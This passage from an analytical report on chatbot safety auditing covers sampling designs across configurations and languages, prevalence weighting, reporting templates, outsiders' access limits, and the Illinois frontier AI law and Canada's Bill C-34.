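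| What the auditor wants to know | One configuration, 600 prompts | Ten configurations, 60 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one tested configuration | ±4 points | ±12 points |
| Average failure rate of all configurations | ±20 points, but the auditor can't calculate this | ±8 points |
| How much configurations differ | No information | A rough estimate |
| Chance of seeing a 1-in-300 failure in a given tested configuration | 87% | 18% |
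| Share of all configurations that could have a serious weakness if no trial fails | Up to 95% | Up to 26% |

In the last row, a serious weakness is one that 60 trials would almost certainly reveal. The estimate in the third row would be very rough because, with ten configurations, the auditor could typically conclude only that the standard deviation is between 5 and 20 points.

The design effect, which Kaur uses for prompts written from one template, also explains the difference between these designs. Here each configuration is a cluster of m trials, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ = 0.1² / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.048:

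effective trials = 600 / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

As evidence about configurations in general, the first auditor's 600 trials are worth about 20 independent ones, and the second auditor's about 157.

The first design is better for a company about to release one configuration and worried about rare failures in it, while the second is better for a regulator who wants to know how the product treats its users as a whole. But the regulator's average will be wrong if the ten configurations don't reflect how people use the product. If 80% of users have free accounts, most of the sample should be free accounts. Outsiders who don't know these shares can still choose ten contrasting configurations, but they should report each result separately instead of presenting the average as the product's failure rate.

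The best number of trials per configuration also depends on how hard it is to set one up. Each may need a new account, a subscription or a connection from another country. By a standard result in survey sampling, if setting up a configuration costs as much as s trials, the most precise average for the money comes from about

m = √[s × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

trials of each. In this example, 60 trials per configuration is the best choice if setting one up costs as much as 180 trials. If it costs as much as five, ten trials per configuration would be better.

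### Crossing configurations with languages and harms

The second auditor could send the same 60 prompts to every configuration instead of splitting 600 different prompts among them. This makes configurations easier to compare, because none gets a harder set by chance, but the audit then covers only 60 distinct requests. If prompts also differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in their failure rates, reusing them lowers the standard error of a comparison between two configurations from 8.2 to 6.1 points but raises the standard error of the overall average from 3.7 to 5.2 points.

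In a fully crossed audit, the auditor tests every harm category in every language on every configuration. Six categories, two languages and ten configurations make 120 combinations, so 600 trials allow five per combination. Five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, a range too wide to support a claim about any one combination. The totals for each category (100 trials) and each language (300 trials) are more useful.

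Testing all six categories in both English and French takes more testing than covering all six in English and only one in French. But the smaller audit would miss a product that handles self-harm badly only in French, unless self-harm was the category it tested in French.

Averages can also hide a language in which a product is unusually unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators of moderation systems report the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages as a main result. They warn that chance produces a gap even when a system serves every language equally well. For example, if a product fails 30% of the time in each of ten languages and the auditor runs 60 trials per language, the best and worst results will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. An auditor should compare the observed gap with the gap expected from chance, and retest the worst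 language with new prompts before calling it less safe.

### Later versions and unlisted harms

Auditors have to save some of their budget to test whether results still hold after an update. Suppose an auditor runs 400 trials now and 200 after the next update, and the failure rate is around 30%. The auditor then has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 11 points in the overall rate. To be detected as reliably, a change in one of six categories would have to be more than twice as large. The later trials should use the same goals, attack and judge.

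Auditors should also use some of their budget for open-ended testing for unlisted harms, which Gaikwad would score separately from the search for listed ones. An auditor might run 500 trials on the listed harms and 100 open-ended trials. The failure rate should come only from the 500, because open-ended testers follow up whatever looks promising, so their success rate would measure something different.

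Gaikwad gives no formula for the score on unlisted harms, and a simple count is easy to inflate by splitting one new harm into several. Auditors could have people who didn't find the harms sort them into categories, then borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If explorers report 40 failures outside the list, and six of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate applies only to similar testers, since people from another country might find many more new kinds.

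For that reason, Gaikwad wants regular funding for evaluators outside Western countries. His experiment in six languages took about two hours on a laptop, so computing costs need not keep them out. Paying native speakers to write prompts and check answers would cost more. Yu and colleagues also recommend letting outsiders submit failures they find. The benchmark's maintainers would check each failure, credit the finder and add it to a new numbered version.

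### Connecting an audit to real use

Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting benchmark results for how common each kind of request is. For each category, they multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by the category's share of real requests. The table applies their formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from a benchmark and request shares from WildChat, the public collection of conversations.

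| Category | Not refused | Share of real requests | Product of the two | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% | 1.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% | 0.12% |

Two of the published results don't match the formula. These errors make violence and extremism look like the largest problem, but under the formula the largest is sexual content, at about six times the next largest category. Even the corrected figures are rough, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and real requests may be easier to refuse than benchmark prompts.

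In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that far more teenagers use ChatGPT, with an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month against 2,300 for Claude. The harm estimate could help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots, since they gave inadequate answers equally often.

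An auditor with access to real conversations can avoid some of these assumptions by judging a random sample of them alongside the targeted trials. If the auditor uses the same judge and the same definition of a failure for both, they can measure how far the failure rate in tests differs from the rate in real use for each category. The auditor would still need targeted trials for failures too rare to appear in the random sample.

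Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin. This is sensible for harms and settings the benchmark omits but wrong as a general rule, because benchmark failure rates can also be higher than those in real use. OpenAI's models, for example, failed far more often on difficult prompts than in real conversations.

### What a report should state

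Kaur found that companies often leave out the counts behind their harm rates. In nine public documents about leading models, only one reported harm rate came with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how strongly results clustered.

One proposed template for reporting tests that find no failures has 22 entries, which evaluators would complete for each harm category and model. The entries include what counts as one trial, the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, an upper limit on the failure rate and the strongest claim the result supports. Evaluators would also report how often their method succeeds against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability.

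The template has no entry for language, access route or date, but other proposals cover most of these. Gaikwad wants every benchmark to state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and access dates, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the judge.

The table combines these ideas in a short report on one result from the Canadian audit.

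| Entry | Claude's app, self-harm |
|---|---|
| Harm tested | Content that induces a child to self-harm, two goals |
| Configuration and dates | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the app, free accounts, May and June 2026 |
| Unit of trial | One conversation of up to 20 turns with a persistent simulated user |
| Exact counts | 0 failures in 12 trials (two goals, two languages, three runs each) |
| 95% upper limit | 22% if the trials are independent, 78% if runs of the same goal always agree |
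| Left out | Other languages, paid accounts, direct requests, other kinds of self-harm content |
| Claim supported | No answer met the failure threshold in these 12 conversations |

The two upper limits are far apart because the audit had only two self-harm goals. Running each goal 50 more times would lower the first limit but leave the second at 78%, so the auditors would do better to add goals.

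A full report should also include the number of discarded trials for each product. Without those numbers, readers of the Canadian audit can't tell whether some products lost more trials than others. When a test finds failures, auditors should report whether a person checked them. They can share the full transcripts privately with the company if publishing them would help others cause harm.

Audit reports also need an entry for severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

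Kaur also recommends that auditors publish their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before testing. Otherwise they could run ten configurations and report only the most striking one. Auditors should still keep the exact prompts secret until after the test.

### Why outsiders can't always run the best design

Spreading trials over many configurations is hardest for outsiders, who most need to do it. A company can switch its own filters on and off, but an outsider has to open accounts and type into the app or automate it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, 600 conversations of 20 turns would take ten days, not counting the two-hour breaks they took whenever they hit a company's limit. More accounts would speed this up, but companies require phone verification for new accounts and may close any that break their rules on automation.

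Hidden routing is harder to work around because companies generally don't reveal which version of a model produced an answer in an app. Wang and colleagues used 11 accounts with the same subscription tier at each company and submitted matching requests to the app and the API within seconds of each other. These precautions rule out some explanations for a difference between the app and the API, but they can't show whether a company is quietly trying a new model on some users.

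Many of these restrictions have good reasons. Limits on automated use keep a few heavy users from slowing the service for everyone, and identity checks make spam and fraud harder. A detailed description of a filter could help people get round it. Routing rules may also be commercially valuable, since they affect the cost of producing each answer.

These reasons justify some control over access, but not denying it to auditors altogether. A company could give approved auditors accounts with higher limits and tell them in confidence which model and filters handled each answer. The company would then know which accounts belonged to auditors and could treat them differently, so auditors should repeat some trials on ordinary accounts and check that the results agree.

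Privacy is the strongest reason for companies to withhold real conversations from auditors. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes, and removing a name may not be enough to hide who wrote a message. But auditors don't need copies of the conversations. They could set the sampling rule and define an unsafe answer, have the company run the analysis on its own computers, and receive only the counts. Someone independent would still have to read a small random sample in a secure setting, because otherwise outsiders would be relying on the company to judge which answers are unsafe.

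### What the law requires

Illinois and Canada take very different approaches. The table describes the Canadian bill as the government introduced it, before any amendments.

| | Illinois frontier AI law | Canada's Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophic risks | Seven types of content and four types of behaviour |
| Main object | The developer's safety framework and its frontier models | Each chatbot service as the public uses it |
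| Information on real use | Reports of critical safety incidents | Number of user complaints, by type |
| Prevalence required | No | No |

Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year from 2028 to perform "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. This is an audit in the broader sense, of a company's procedures, so a developer could pass it without anyone outside the company measuring a failure rate.

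The harms are also far more extreme than most of those in chatbot audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before final passage, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one teenager at a time would not meet that definition.

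The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report must list the model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. Auditors could compare the supported languages with those in which the developer reports safety results. But a change to an app's system prompt or filters might not trigger a new report.

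Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new audits to the third-party audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In both cases, lawmakers no longer rely only on what companies report about themselves.

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is closer to the kind of audit that Steel and colleagues ran. It would apply to chatbots that people in Canada can use through a website or app and that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users or are smaller services that the government designates. Because the duties apply to the service, a company could not rely on good API results if its app performed badly.

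The bill sets a fixed list of seven types of harmful content. It also names four harmful behaviours, to which the government could add by regulation: posing as a human, posing as a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, and encouraging self-harm or serious violence. Steel and colleagues tested only content types, so a product could do well in their audit and still manipulate lonely users into emotional attachment, which the bill would cover.

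Each company would have to submit a digital safety plan with its own assessment of the risks, its safety measures and how well they work, judged by indicators it chooses itself. The plan would also have to include the number of times users flagged harmful content or behaviour. That number depends on how easy the flag button is to find and on who uses it, and it can miss harmful content that users wanted, such as self-harm advice given to a teenager who asked for it.

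The bill would require social media companies to report the volume of harmful content on their services, but it has no such rule for chatbots. It also explicitly exempts companies from having to search their services for harmful content. Approved research organisations could request some of the data behind a safety plan, but not the conversations themselves, so they couldn't use this route to draw a random sample and estimate prevalence.

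The government could close part of this gap without amending the bill, because regulations can add to the information a safety plan must contain. A regulation could require each company to judge a random sample of conversations every year and report the number of unsafe ones, the sample size and the judge's error rates. Companies would still define and count the failures themselves unless the regulator also set the definitions and had someone independent check a sample of the verdicts.
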